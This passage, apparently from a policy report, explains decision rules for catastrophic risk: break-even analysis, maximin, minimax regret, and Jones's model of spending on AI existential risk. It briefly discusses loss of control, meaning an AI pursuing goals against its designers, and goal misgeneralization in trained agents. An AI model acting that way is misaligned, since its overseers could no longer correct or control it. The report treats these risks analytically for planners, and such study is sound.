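
The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more radical conclusion from heavy tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), which analyses improbable catastrophes whose damage nobody can confidently put an upper limit on. Under the premises of his "dismal theorem", the expected loss from such catastrophes is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

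One premise is that people have only limited data about how widely outcomes vary. Even after they update on all the evidence, their probability distribution over outcomes has a heavier tail than it would if they knew the spread exactly. The other premise is that the harm from losing a given amount of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the total loss of welfare roughly doubles each time consumption halves. If each further halving is at least half as probable as the one before, it adds about as much to the expected loss as the last one did, or more, so the expected loss grows without limit. With a bell curve of known spread, the probability of further halvings eventually falls much faster than this, and the expected loss is finite. When people have to estimate the spread from limited data, the probability falls too slowly for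 the expected loss to be finite.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distribution, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. For example, if consumption could never fall below some minimum, it could halve only so many times, and the expected loss would be finite. Expected deaths are always finite because the number of people is finite.

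The theorem also gives no way to choose between policies if the expected loss is infinite under all of them, even if one makes catastrophe much less likely. And no society can spend an unlimited amount on preventing a single danger.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to how he had formulated them. A modest version of his argument holds despite the objections. If an analyst assumes a maximum loss to make the expected loss finite, the estimate may depend heavily on that maximum, as it does for epidemics. The analyst should therefore report the maximum and show how the estimate changes with it.

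### Loss of human control over AI

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions against the intentions of its designers or users. Its severity is harder to estimate than that of a pandemic or a blackout. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, brought together by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged this severity difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

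The memo does not include a calculation, so this example is invented. Suppose that one loss-of-control event in 100 kills all 8.2 billion people and the other 99 kill nobody. The average severity is 82 million deaths. If only one event in 10,000 kills everyone, the average is 820,000. The severity estimate here depends entirely on the probability of the worst outcome, so an analyst who can't estimate probabilities can't choose between the two figures.

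A pandemic estimate has this problem too, but the analyst can reduce it by specifying the pathogen. The term "loss of control" leaves open what the system does, what equipment it can reach and how long people take to stop it. It also leaves open the unit of harm, which might be deleted files, financial losses or deaths. The analyst cannot average over all the possible events because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, nobody can list them all.

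Severity is easier to estimate for narrower scenarios. If an AI system disabled a cloud provider for a week, an analyst could use the loss models used for cyberattacks. The estimate would apply to that outage, not to loss of control in general. Caputo and colleagues suggest a related approach for risks that nobody can quantify. Risk managers would choose a set of representative scenarios and put a system in the highest risk tier if it could fully bring about one of them, and in a lower tier if it could do so only partly.

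### Larger events are usually rarer

Severity and likelihood are often linked, so estimating them separately and then multiplying can be a mistake. Using the recent rate of outbreaks, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 occurs once every 59 years on average, and one at least as intense as the 1918 influenza once every 400 years. By their measure, the 1918 pandemic was about 17 times as intense as COVID-19. An analyst who multiplied the severity of the 1918 pandemic by the frequency of pandemics at least as intense as COVID-19 would overstate the danger from 1918-scale pandemics almost sevenfold.

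Insurers avoid this mistake by using a curve that gives the annual probability of exceeding each level of severity. The area under the curve is the expected severity per year, which weights large events by how often they occur. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, takes the same approach.

Larger attacks are probably rarer because they are harder to carry out, as GovAI's study of the grid suggests. But attackers who manage one large attack may be able to repeat it, and some will try to cause as much harm as possible, so the rate at which natural disasters become rarer with size may be a poor guide. AI could also change that rate for attacks by making large ones easier.

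If a severity figure is for a reasonable worst case, readers should therefore not multiply it by the probability of any attack at all.

### Reporting the estimate

A wide estimate is best reported in orders of magnitude. The result of the compounding example is better written as "from a few thousand to a few million deaths, with a median of about 100,000" than as "1,853 to 5,396,000", because the inputs aren't precise enough to support exact figures. The analyst should also state whether the range covers uncertainty in structure and behaviour or only in the inputs.

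When several models fit the evidence, a report should show their results side by side, as in Corral's comparison of 21 million, 109 million and infinity. Averaging all three would give infinity, and averaging only the first two would hide the disagreement. It also helps to include models with different assumptions about how people respond, such as one in which they keep their distance from each other and one in which they don't.

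Readers also need to know which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. Suppose the estimate is the product of three inputs, one uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction and the other two by a factor of only 2. On a logarithmic scale, the first input accounts for about 96% of the variance in the product, so research on the other two would barely narrow the estimate.

The precision a severity estimate needs depends on the decision. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply, in which planners wanted the reservoirs to meet demand in full with at least 95% reliability. The researchers started by working out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the system miss that target, rather than by making a detailed climate forecast. They then needed to know only whether the future climate would be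 too dry. A severity analyst can similarly start by asking what death toll or loss would change the decision.

An analyst can sometimes choose between options even when the range of severity estimates is wide. If one safeguard would prevent 30% of deaths and another, at the same cost, would prevent 20%, the first saves more lives whatever the death toll. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that the alternative is extra hospital capacity that could save up to 50,000 people. The 30% safeguard then saves more lives only if the toll without either would exceed about 167,000. In the compounding example, the hospitals would save more lives at the median toll of 100,000, but the safeguard would save more at the mean of 1.9 million. The analyst should say that the estimate doesn't settle which option is better, because the hospitals would save more lives in about 58% of cases but the safeguard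 would save far more in the worst ones.

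## Calculating how likely the harm must be for a safeguard to pay

A decision maker can sometimes use a severity estimate without knowing the likelihood, by working out how likely the event would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. This is called break-even analysis.

Suppose an event has an annual probability p and would cause an average loss of L. A safeguard that removes a share r of the risk prevents an expected loss of r × p × L a year, so it is worth buying if that is more than its yearly cost, C. The two are equal at the *break-even probability*:

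p\* = C / (r × L)

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the risk of an event that would cause $1 trillion of harm. The break-even probability is 0.04% a year, or once in 2,500 years. If the analyst knows only that the loss would be between $30 billion and $30 trillion, the break-even probability is between about 1.3% and 0.0013% a year. A decision maker who is confident that the event's probability is above 1.3% a year should buy the safeguard, and one who is confident that it is below 0.0013% should not. Between those two probabilities, whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on how large the loss would be.

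People can often judge whether a probability is above or below some level even when they can't estimate the probability itself. The biology specialists surveyed in 2025 gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. At $10 million a death, such an epidemic would cause at least $1 trillion of harm, so p\* for the invented safeguard is at most 0.04%. The specialists' estimate could be seven times too high and the safeguard would still be worth buying.

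That conclusion depends on the safeguard halving the risk of all human-caused epidemics. A safeguard on AI models would affect only attackers who use them. If it removed 5% of the total risk, p\* would rise to 0.4%, and the specialists' estimate of 0.3% would be too low to justify the safeguard.

L should be the mean loss, not the median. In the earlier example of three uncertain factors, at $10 million a death, the median of 100,000 deaths gives a p\* of 0.04% and the mean of 1.9 million gives 0.002%.

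To justify buying a safeguard, we need a lower bound on the likelihood of harm that is above p\*. A record with no attacks gives only an upper bound, which can justify rejecting the safeguard if it is below p\* but can't justify buying it.

### Break-even analysis in US regulation

Circular A-4 is the guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives US agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. OMB revised it in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The administration rescinded the revision that month (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025).

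In the 2003 version, OMB recommends break-even analysis, which it calls "threshold analysis", for effects that agencies can't quantify. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, notes that agencies use the method widely, but that OMB presents it as an aid to judgement, not a decisive test. Agencies often have reason to use it because, according to Robinson, many analyses of major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some contain no figures for benefits.

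Sunstein, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which values in that range are more probable, but the rule should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He argues that it would be a mistake, for the same reason, to ban a technology, such as certain uses of AI, that has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion.

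The $150 million and $5 billion must be benefits that already account for the likelihood of an attack. If they were the losses the rule would prevent in an attack, the rule would be worth its cost only if the annual chance of an attack were above 67% for the $150 million figure or 2% for the $5 billion figure. A severity-only analysis estimates the losses prevented in an attack, so an analyst can't use its results directly in Sunstein's example.

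### When the range does not settle the question

Break-even analysis gives no clear answer if the plausible likelihoods fall on both sides of p\*, or if p\* is so uncertain that it could be above or below all of them. If p\* ranges from 0.0013% to 1.3% and the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 0.5%, the safeguard might be an excellent purchase or a waste of money. The analyst can then try to narrow the estimate of whichever input contributes most to the range of p\*, or look for a cheaper safeguard, which would have a lower p\*. Sunstein notes that in its 2003 circular, OMB also lets agencies consider postponing a decision while they collect data but warns that delay has costs too.

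Farber doubts that agencies can set reliable bounds. Agencies use break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, and he sees no reason to expect their highest and lowest values to be much more reliable. Officials failed to anticipate that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. He attributes such failures partly to groupthink and to people's tendency to look for evidence that supports their beliefs. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may also come to treat a small risk as zero.

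He also warns against asking only whether the benefit will *probably* exceed the cost. As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $100 million and has a 90% chance of preventing $50 million of harm and a 10% chance of preventing $5 billion. It will probably cost more than it saves, but its expected benefit is $545 million.

### Losses without a limit

As L grows, p\* approaches zero. If the loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero justifies any cost, and the test no longer distinguishes good safeguards from bad ones.

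Human extinction comes close to this. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of its cost, $600 trillion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal dispute over whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million by the number of people then alive, about 6.8 billion. It then begins to add future lives, at $129,000 for each year of life. The last row of this table multiplies that value by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10¹⁶ future years of life. The break-even probabilities are for the hypothetical safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk.

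| What the loss includes | Loss | Break-even probability, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's minimum for extinction | $600 trillion | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Everyone alive in 2009 | $34 quadrillion | 1 in 85 million |
| 10¹⁶ future years of life | $1.3 sextillion | 1 in 3 trillion |

No evidence could show that an annual probability is below 1 in 3 trillion, so anyone who accepts the last row would have to buy such a safeguard against every imaginable cause of extinction. For example, some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a form of matter that could collapse the planet into a dense sphere. By this arithmetic, regulators should perhaps have banned accelerators because of that suggestion alone.

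The objection is known as *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. He can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile, however little the victim believes him.

One reply is to cap L. Phillips-Robins argues that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. A cap gives a definite p\*, but raising the cap from the value in the table's first row to the value in the second lowers p\* by a factor of more than 50.

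Another reply is to give less credence to larger claims. A claim that a policy would save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim that it would save billions may mean the evaluation has gone wrong. If each tenfold increase in the claimed loss makes the claim a hundred times less credible, the expected loss falls as the claim grows. Phillips-Robins notes that some statistical models produce this pattern when the estimate is very uncertain. He therefore wants agencies to give a plausible argument in words for any calculation that relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

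The second reply is better at distinguishing between the cases in this subject. An engineered pandemic has a known mechanism, and experiments can test some of the steps an attacker would have to take. A claim that an AI system might destroy humanity in some unspecified way has no steps to test, so it deserves a larger discount. But the discount is a judgement about likelihood, so an analyst who applies it is no longer relying on severity alone.

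Neither reply removes the difficulty completely. Phillips-Robins describes a series of options that starts with saving one life for certain. Each new option has a slightly lower chance of success than the last but would save far more lives, so it seems better. After enough steps, the chance of success is tiny, and anyone who rejects the final option has to say which step was the mistake.

### Jones on spending to reduce existential risk from AI

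The economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), taking the development of AI as given. He values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per person ($85,000). He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he says there is little sense that this amount was optimal.

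Jones's model assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Each further dollar achieves less than the last, so the model calculates how much to spend as well as whether to spend anything. The best amount is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, without counting future generations. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, the average was 8.1%, but the best amount was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective spending.

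Jones's condition for spending nothing depends on whether the first dollar spent would break even. Under his other baseline assumptions, that dollar breaks even when the risk is roughly 0.25% over the decade.

However, the spending in the baseline result would cost more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. Counting all ten years would raise the break-even risk about tenfold, to roughly 2.5%. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is probably too high as well.

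Jones also claims, more modestly, that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of his scenarios. Over ten years this would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would be worthwhile if it removed about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under his baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would remove about a thirtieth, which is too little to justify the cost. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of spending removes, so his baseline is a guess, and a more optimistic guess would make the spending worthwhile.

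The corrected break-even risk of 2.5% is still useful for deciding whether to spend. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures and expects the danger within ten years should favour spending, because their estimate is well above the break-even risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should favour it only if they also care about future generations. Jones's modest allowance for future people triples the value at stake, which would lower the break-even risk to about 0.8%.

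### When the costs are unknown too

Break-even analysis needs a value for C, and the cost of a safeguard includes any benefits that people give up because of it. If a restriction on AI costs $200 million a year to enforce and also prevents useful research worth B a year, then

p\* = (C + B) / (r × L)

If the loss would be $1 trillion and the safeguard halves the risk, the break-even likelihood p\* is 0.04% when no research is lost and about 10% when the lost research is worth $50 billion a year. An analyst who can't estimate B, the value of the lost research, therefore can't tell whether the likelihood is above or below p\*, however good the severity estimate is.

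Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest acceptable risk by assuming a value for AI's benefits. In their baseline, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and society should develop it only if the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They call the growth assumption optimistic, and a smaller benefit would presumably justify even less risk.

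Growiec and Prettner also estimate what society should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. Even at the low level of risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, they find that it should pay at least 10% of consumption every year. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But they compare risky AI with AI that the spending has made completely safe, so paying 10% would be worthwhile only if it bought a safeguard that works perfectly.

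Sunstein describes a worse case, in which a technology's harms and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, and nobody can assign probabilities to either. Break-even analysis can't help there, so a decision maker needs a rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as maximin or minimax regret.

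## Maximin and minimax regret

A decision maker who cannot assign probabilities can still compare options if she can list the possible states of the world and estimate each option's value in each one. Two well-known rules, maximin and minimax regret, use only this information. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, trace maximin to a 1950 work by the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to a 1951 paper by Savage, who later argued that people always have probabilities.

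Write u(a, s) for the value of option a in state s. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose the a that maximises minₛ u(a, s)

The *regret* of an option in a given state is how much less it is worth there than the best option available:

regret(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

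choose the a that minimises maxₛ regret(a, s)

In this invented example, a government decides whether a developer may release an AI model to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or not release it. The states describe what attackers would do with the model if they could get it. The first three columns of figures are net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Option | No misuse | Limited misuse | Catastrophic misuse | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
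|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 60 | −900 | −900 | 900 |
| Restricted release | 80 | 55 | −90 | −90 | 90 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin selects withholding, because both other options could end in a loss. The best available results in the three states are 100, 60 and 0. Restricted release falls short of these by 20, 5 and 90, so its largest regret is 90. The largest regret for withholding is 100, if nobody would have misused the model, and for open release it is 900, if there is a catastrophe. Minimax regret selects restricted release because its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

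*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. Decision theorists do agree on first discarding any option that is worse than another in every state, but this example has no such option.

### What changes the choice

Removing an unselected option can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the developer rules out open release, which neither rule selected. The best available results are now 80, 55 and 0, so the largest regret from withholding falls to 80, while the largest from restricted release is still 90. Minimax regret now selects withholding.

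Withholding also beats open release when those are the only two options, with a maximum regret of 100 against 900. It wins against either alternative alone but loses when all three are available. A lobbyist who wanted restricted release could exploit this by keeping open release on the list, even if nobody would accept it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which is mainly about infrastructure investment, finds that this dependence on other options is very widespread under minimax regret. Comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

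Adding an option can change the regret ranking of the others only if it beats all of them in at least one state, because regret is measured against the best result in each state. An analyst therefore needs to decide only whether to include options that meet this condition.

The severity estimate can also change the choice. With all three options available, minimax regret switches to withholding once the catastrophic loss under restricted release passes $100 billion, so an error of only 11% in the $90 billion estimate would reverse the decision. By comparison, two careful estimates of the cost of the same blackout differed fivefold. The estimated loss under open release matters much less here, because any figure above $90 billion leads to the same choice.

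Maximin has almost the opposite problem, because it selects withholding whether restricted release could lose $90 billion or $90. That choice depends on the assumption that withholding can't lead to any loss. If the withheld model would have helped scientists find a vaccine for a natural pandemic, withholding might cost more than $90 billion, and maximin would then select restricted release. Sunstein warns that eliminating one worst case can create new risks whose probability is also unknown.

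### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what their own place in it would be. He thinks they would use maximin, but he also calls it an "unusual rule" that makes sense only in special circumstances. Sunstein quotes his three conditions:

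- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely uncertain about them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls says that the case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. In the release example, withholding guarantees zero, so a government that cares about the $80 billion it might gain from restricted release doesn't meet the condition about gains. If it also regards a loss of $900 billion as unacceptable but one of $90 billion as bearable, it has a reason to reject open release but not to withhold the model.

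Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). His illustration, which Sunstein reproduces, is a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be foolhardy to take the first for an extra $50. Gardiner concludes that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold.

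Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise, his principle would require precautions against any disaster someone could imagine. But calling a threat realistic, like calling one credible, is a judgement about its likelihood, so people still need some view of likelihood to decide which threats to consider.

The condition about gains is also hard to apply. Gardiner argues that climate change meets it because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are manageable for the world economy. Sunstein replies that the costs would almost certainly include much higher energy prices, and with them more unemployment and poverty. Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops were a good case for precaution, but Sunstein considers that example badly out of date.

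Other critics doubt that any one rule can express what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Proofs by the philosopher Martin Peterson show that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Defenders of the principle had claimed that cases where probabilities are missing were exempt, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proofs to those cases.

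### Sunstein's objections and Harsanyi's

Sunstein considers several objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown. One is that the argument for it is trivial. Anyone would pay $1 to eliminate an unknown chance of catastrophe, without needing a theory to justify it, but precautions in real disputes are expensive. Sunstein thinks this objection has force, because eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Anyone who still recommends maximin in such cases has to defend it without Rawls's condition about gains.

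Many economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid any chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when nobody can assign probabilities, because it assumes that the chance being avoided is small. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* similarly distinguishes two reasons a person may focus on the worst case. She may lack sharp probabilities and decide pessimistically, or she may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows how probable they are. Only the second is risk aversion. But Sunstein accepts that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to eliminate the risk at enormous cost.

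Pure uncertainty is rare, as Sunstein concedes, so Gardiner's argument seldom applies. A rough range of probabilities is often enough to settle the decision without either rule. If the only possibilities in the release example were no misuse and catastrophe, restricted release would have the highest expected value when the chance of catastrophe was between about 2.4% and 47%. Below that range open release would be better, and above it withholding would be. An official who is confident that the chance of catastrophe is between 3% and 35% can therefore choose restricted release on expected value, even if she has no idea how probable limited misuse is.

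The economist John Harsanyi rejects maximin altogether in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires an immediate flight. The worst outcome of taking the second is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi argues that behaviour should not depend entirely on a very unlikely event.

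The example shows only that maximin is bad advice for someone who knows something about the odds, since airlines have safety records and the traveller can find out roughly how probable a crash is. Rawls would accept that. But Harsanyi makes the broader claim that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it agrees, or nearly agrees, with maximising expected value (measured in welfare, not money). Testing that claim requires probabilities, so it won't persuade someone who thinks there are none.

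Sunstein's further objection doesn't depend on probabilities for the catastrophes. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser but still very bad hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. It can eliminate any hazard at a high price. Under maximin, it might spend everything on the unknown catastrophes and have nothing left for very bad events that will almost certainly happen. A regulator who considers AI misuse on its own will not notice this problem, because the other hazards aren't in her table.

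He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might produce $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, but a society that can easily absorb the $10 million loss should probably allow it. If the worst case were mass death and the possible benefit modest, a ban would probably be right. This is a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and it requires at least a rough idea of how much better or worse each outcome is.

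He also cites experiments on distributing goods and services, in which most people preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum. A government could similarly refuse any option that might lose more than $100 billion and choose freely among the rest. In the example, that would exclude open release and permit restricted release. The result would depend heavily on where the government set the limit and, for options close to it, on the accuracy of the severity estimate.

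### The Laplace and Hurwicz rules

Under the *Laplace rule*, the decision-maker gives every state the same probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value. In the release example, the expected values are −$247 billion for open release, $15 billion for restricted release and zero for withholding, so the decision-maker chooses restricted release.

However, the answer depends on how the analyst divides up the states. If she splits catastrophic misuse into a biological attack and a cyberattack, with the same losses in each, there are four states and the chance of catastrophe rises from a third to a half. Restricted release then averages −$11 billion, and the rule selects withholding, even though nothing about the world has changed. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) calls this the most influential objection to the rule.

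The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, he meant it for situations where the evidence is too sparse for probabilities. The decision maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The *Hurwicz rule* selects the option with the highest score. A weight α of 0 gives maximin, and a weight of 1 gives *maximax*, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. In the release example, the rule selects withholding if α is below about 0.53, restricted release if α is between 0.53 and 0.976, and open release if α is higher.

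These cut-offs match the break-even probabilities of 47% and 2.4% because the weight on the worst outcome plays the same role here as a probability of catastrophe. A government that put a weight of 0.9 on the best outcome would be acting as though catastrophe had a 10% chance, but it would not have to defend 10% as an estimate. The Hurwicz rule also ignores everything between the extremes. If limited misuse under restricted release cost $80 billion instead of gaining $55 billion, restricted release would still get the same score.

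### Milnor's impossibility result

One way to choose among the rules is to list the properties a good rule should have and look for a rule with all of them. The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules this way in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND study that appeared as a book chapter in 1954. He found that no rule has every property on his list.

Adding an option should not change how a decision rule ranks the existing options against each other. Under minimax regret it can, as the removal of open release showed. Duplicating a state should not change the ranking either, but it can under the Laplace rule.

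Maximin and the Hurwicz rule fail a different test, which TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) calls "bonus invariance". If every option gains the same amount in one state, the choice should stay the same, since the decision maker gets the bonus whatever she does. Suppose an unrelated windfall of $95 billion arrives in the catastrophic state under all three options. The worst outcome of restricted release is now a gain of $5 billion, while that of withholding is still zero, so maximin switches to restricted release. Minimax regret is unaffected, because the windfall raises every option's payoff equally.

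The impossibility follows from another of Milnor's proofs, which shows that maximin is the only rule with a certain set of seven properties. Maximin ranks all options consistently, ignores how people label the options and states, prefers any option that is better in every state, and does not reverse a ranking because of vanishingly small changes in value. Adding options or duplicating states does not change how it ranks the existing options, and it never ranks a random choice between two equally good options below either of them. Since maximin lacks bonus invariance, no rule can have that property along with the other seven.

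That proof is weaker support for maximin than it may seem. Puppe and Schlag point out that Milnor assumed every payoff is possible in every state. If every possible outcome in a bad state is worse than any possible outcome in a good one, a rule that ignores the bad state also has all seven properties. In that case, the properties alone give no reason to concentrate on the catastrophe.

Gustafsson proves a newer impossibility theorem with a short example. Suppose option A is worth 2 in one state and 1 in another, and option B is worth 1 and 2. With no information about the states, they are equally good. Splitting the second state in two makes A worth (2, 1, 1) and B worth (1, 2, 2). If splitting states makes no difference, they are still equally good. A third option, C, is worth (2, 2, 1). It has the same values as B in a different order, so it must be as good as B, and therefore as good as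 A. Yet C is better than A in one state and equal in the others, so C should be better.

Gustafsson recommends accepting that splitting states can matter. If it can, the standard objection to the Laplace rule counts against every plausible rule, and analysts need a principled way to divide the states whichever rule they use. He suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of states.

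Maximin avoids the contradiction by treating A and C as equally good, since both have a worst outcome of 1, but this is also a weakness. Suppose the government could withhold the model but publish its safety research, for a gain of $10 billion if nobody would have misused the model and zero otherwise. Maximin gives no reason to prefer this to withholding everything. A tie-breaking rule would fix the problem in this case but sacrifice one of the other properties.

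### Manski and the case for minimax regret in policy

The economist Charles Manski has helped make minimax regret a common tool for studying policy under uncertainty. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, reports that minimax has been the most widely used approach in theoretical work on policy choice since his 2004 paper, and that researchers usually apply it to regret. According to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), Manski's 2024 work also mainly studies minimax regret.

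Minimax regret is appealing partly because the largest regret measures how far from the best choice a policy could turn out to be, as *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains. A policy can incur regret by being too cautious as well as by not being cautious enough. *Producing Policy Recommendations* interprets the largest regret as the most that a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for choosing the wrong policy. For restricted release, that would be $90 billion.

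Minimax regret is also sensitive to evidence that makes no difference under maximin. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now, on a scale from 0 to 1, but knows only what share of them would prefer a new policy. The new policy might turn out worse, so maximin always selects the status quo, however many people want the change. Minimax regret selects the new policy if the share who prefer it is greater than the current average welfare, so an average of 0.5 would require more than half. Similarly, if tests of a release programme's safeguards cut the estimated catastrophic loss from $90 billion to $10 billion, the minimax regret choice could change, but maximin would still select withholding.

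The same study shows, however, that minimax regret still involves implicit probabilities. When a planner chooses between an option of known value and one whose value is known only as a range, minimax regret leads to the same choice as assuming the midpoint of the range. With open release excluded, restricted release is worth between −$90 billion and $80 billion, with a midpoint of −$5 billion, so the rule selects withholding. Someone who thought catastrophe and no misuse equally probable would make the same choice. An official who thinks a catastrophe is possible but improbable should not accept that choice just because the rule doesn't require a probability.

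Climate researchers have used minimax regret for the kind of structural uncertainty that also affects severity models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) represents uncertainty about the right climate and economic models as 100 states of the world. The researchers found the best policy for each state, calculated how much worse each candidate policy would do there, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. They also considered minimizing the average shortfall, which gives every state equal weight. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes minimax regret as less conservative than maximin.

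Minimax regret problems are harder to solve when a policy can depend on data that have not yet arrived, because the planner has to compare every possible way of responding to the data. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) reports that mathematicians know the exact minimax regret rule in very few such cases, and proposes a method for approximating it.

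Recent work has also applied these rules to AI, though mostly not to decisions about release. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes both rules when discussing how to make predictions and choose treatments with missing data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of minimax regret to train AI agents, because an agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. The method selects the behaviour with the lowest expected regret when an adversary chooses the training situations to make that regret as large as possible. This adversary resembles a human attacker who looks for a system's weakest point. But researchers can measure regret in training by running the agent again, whereas a government can't rerun a catastrophe to find out what it would have lost.

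### When each rule is defensible

A decision maker needs none of these rules if one option has the highest expected value at every likelihood within the bounds she can defend.

Maximin is most defensible when the safe option requires little sacrifice and the alternatives have a much worse possible outcome. For example, a developer might delay a model by a week to fix a flaw that could help someone build a weapon, even with no idea how likely that is. The TU Delft lecture recommends maximin to officials responsible for health, security or safety, but such officials can also do great harm by blocking a useful drug or technology. When the safe option requires a large sacrifice, the argument for maximin is weak unless people would give up almost anything to avoid the alternative. Sunstein still thinks strong protection against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability is reasonable when waiting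 for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

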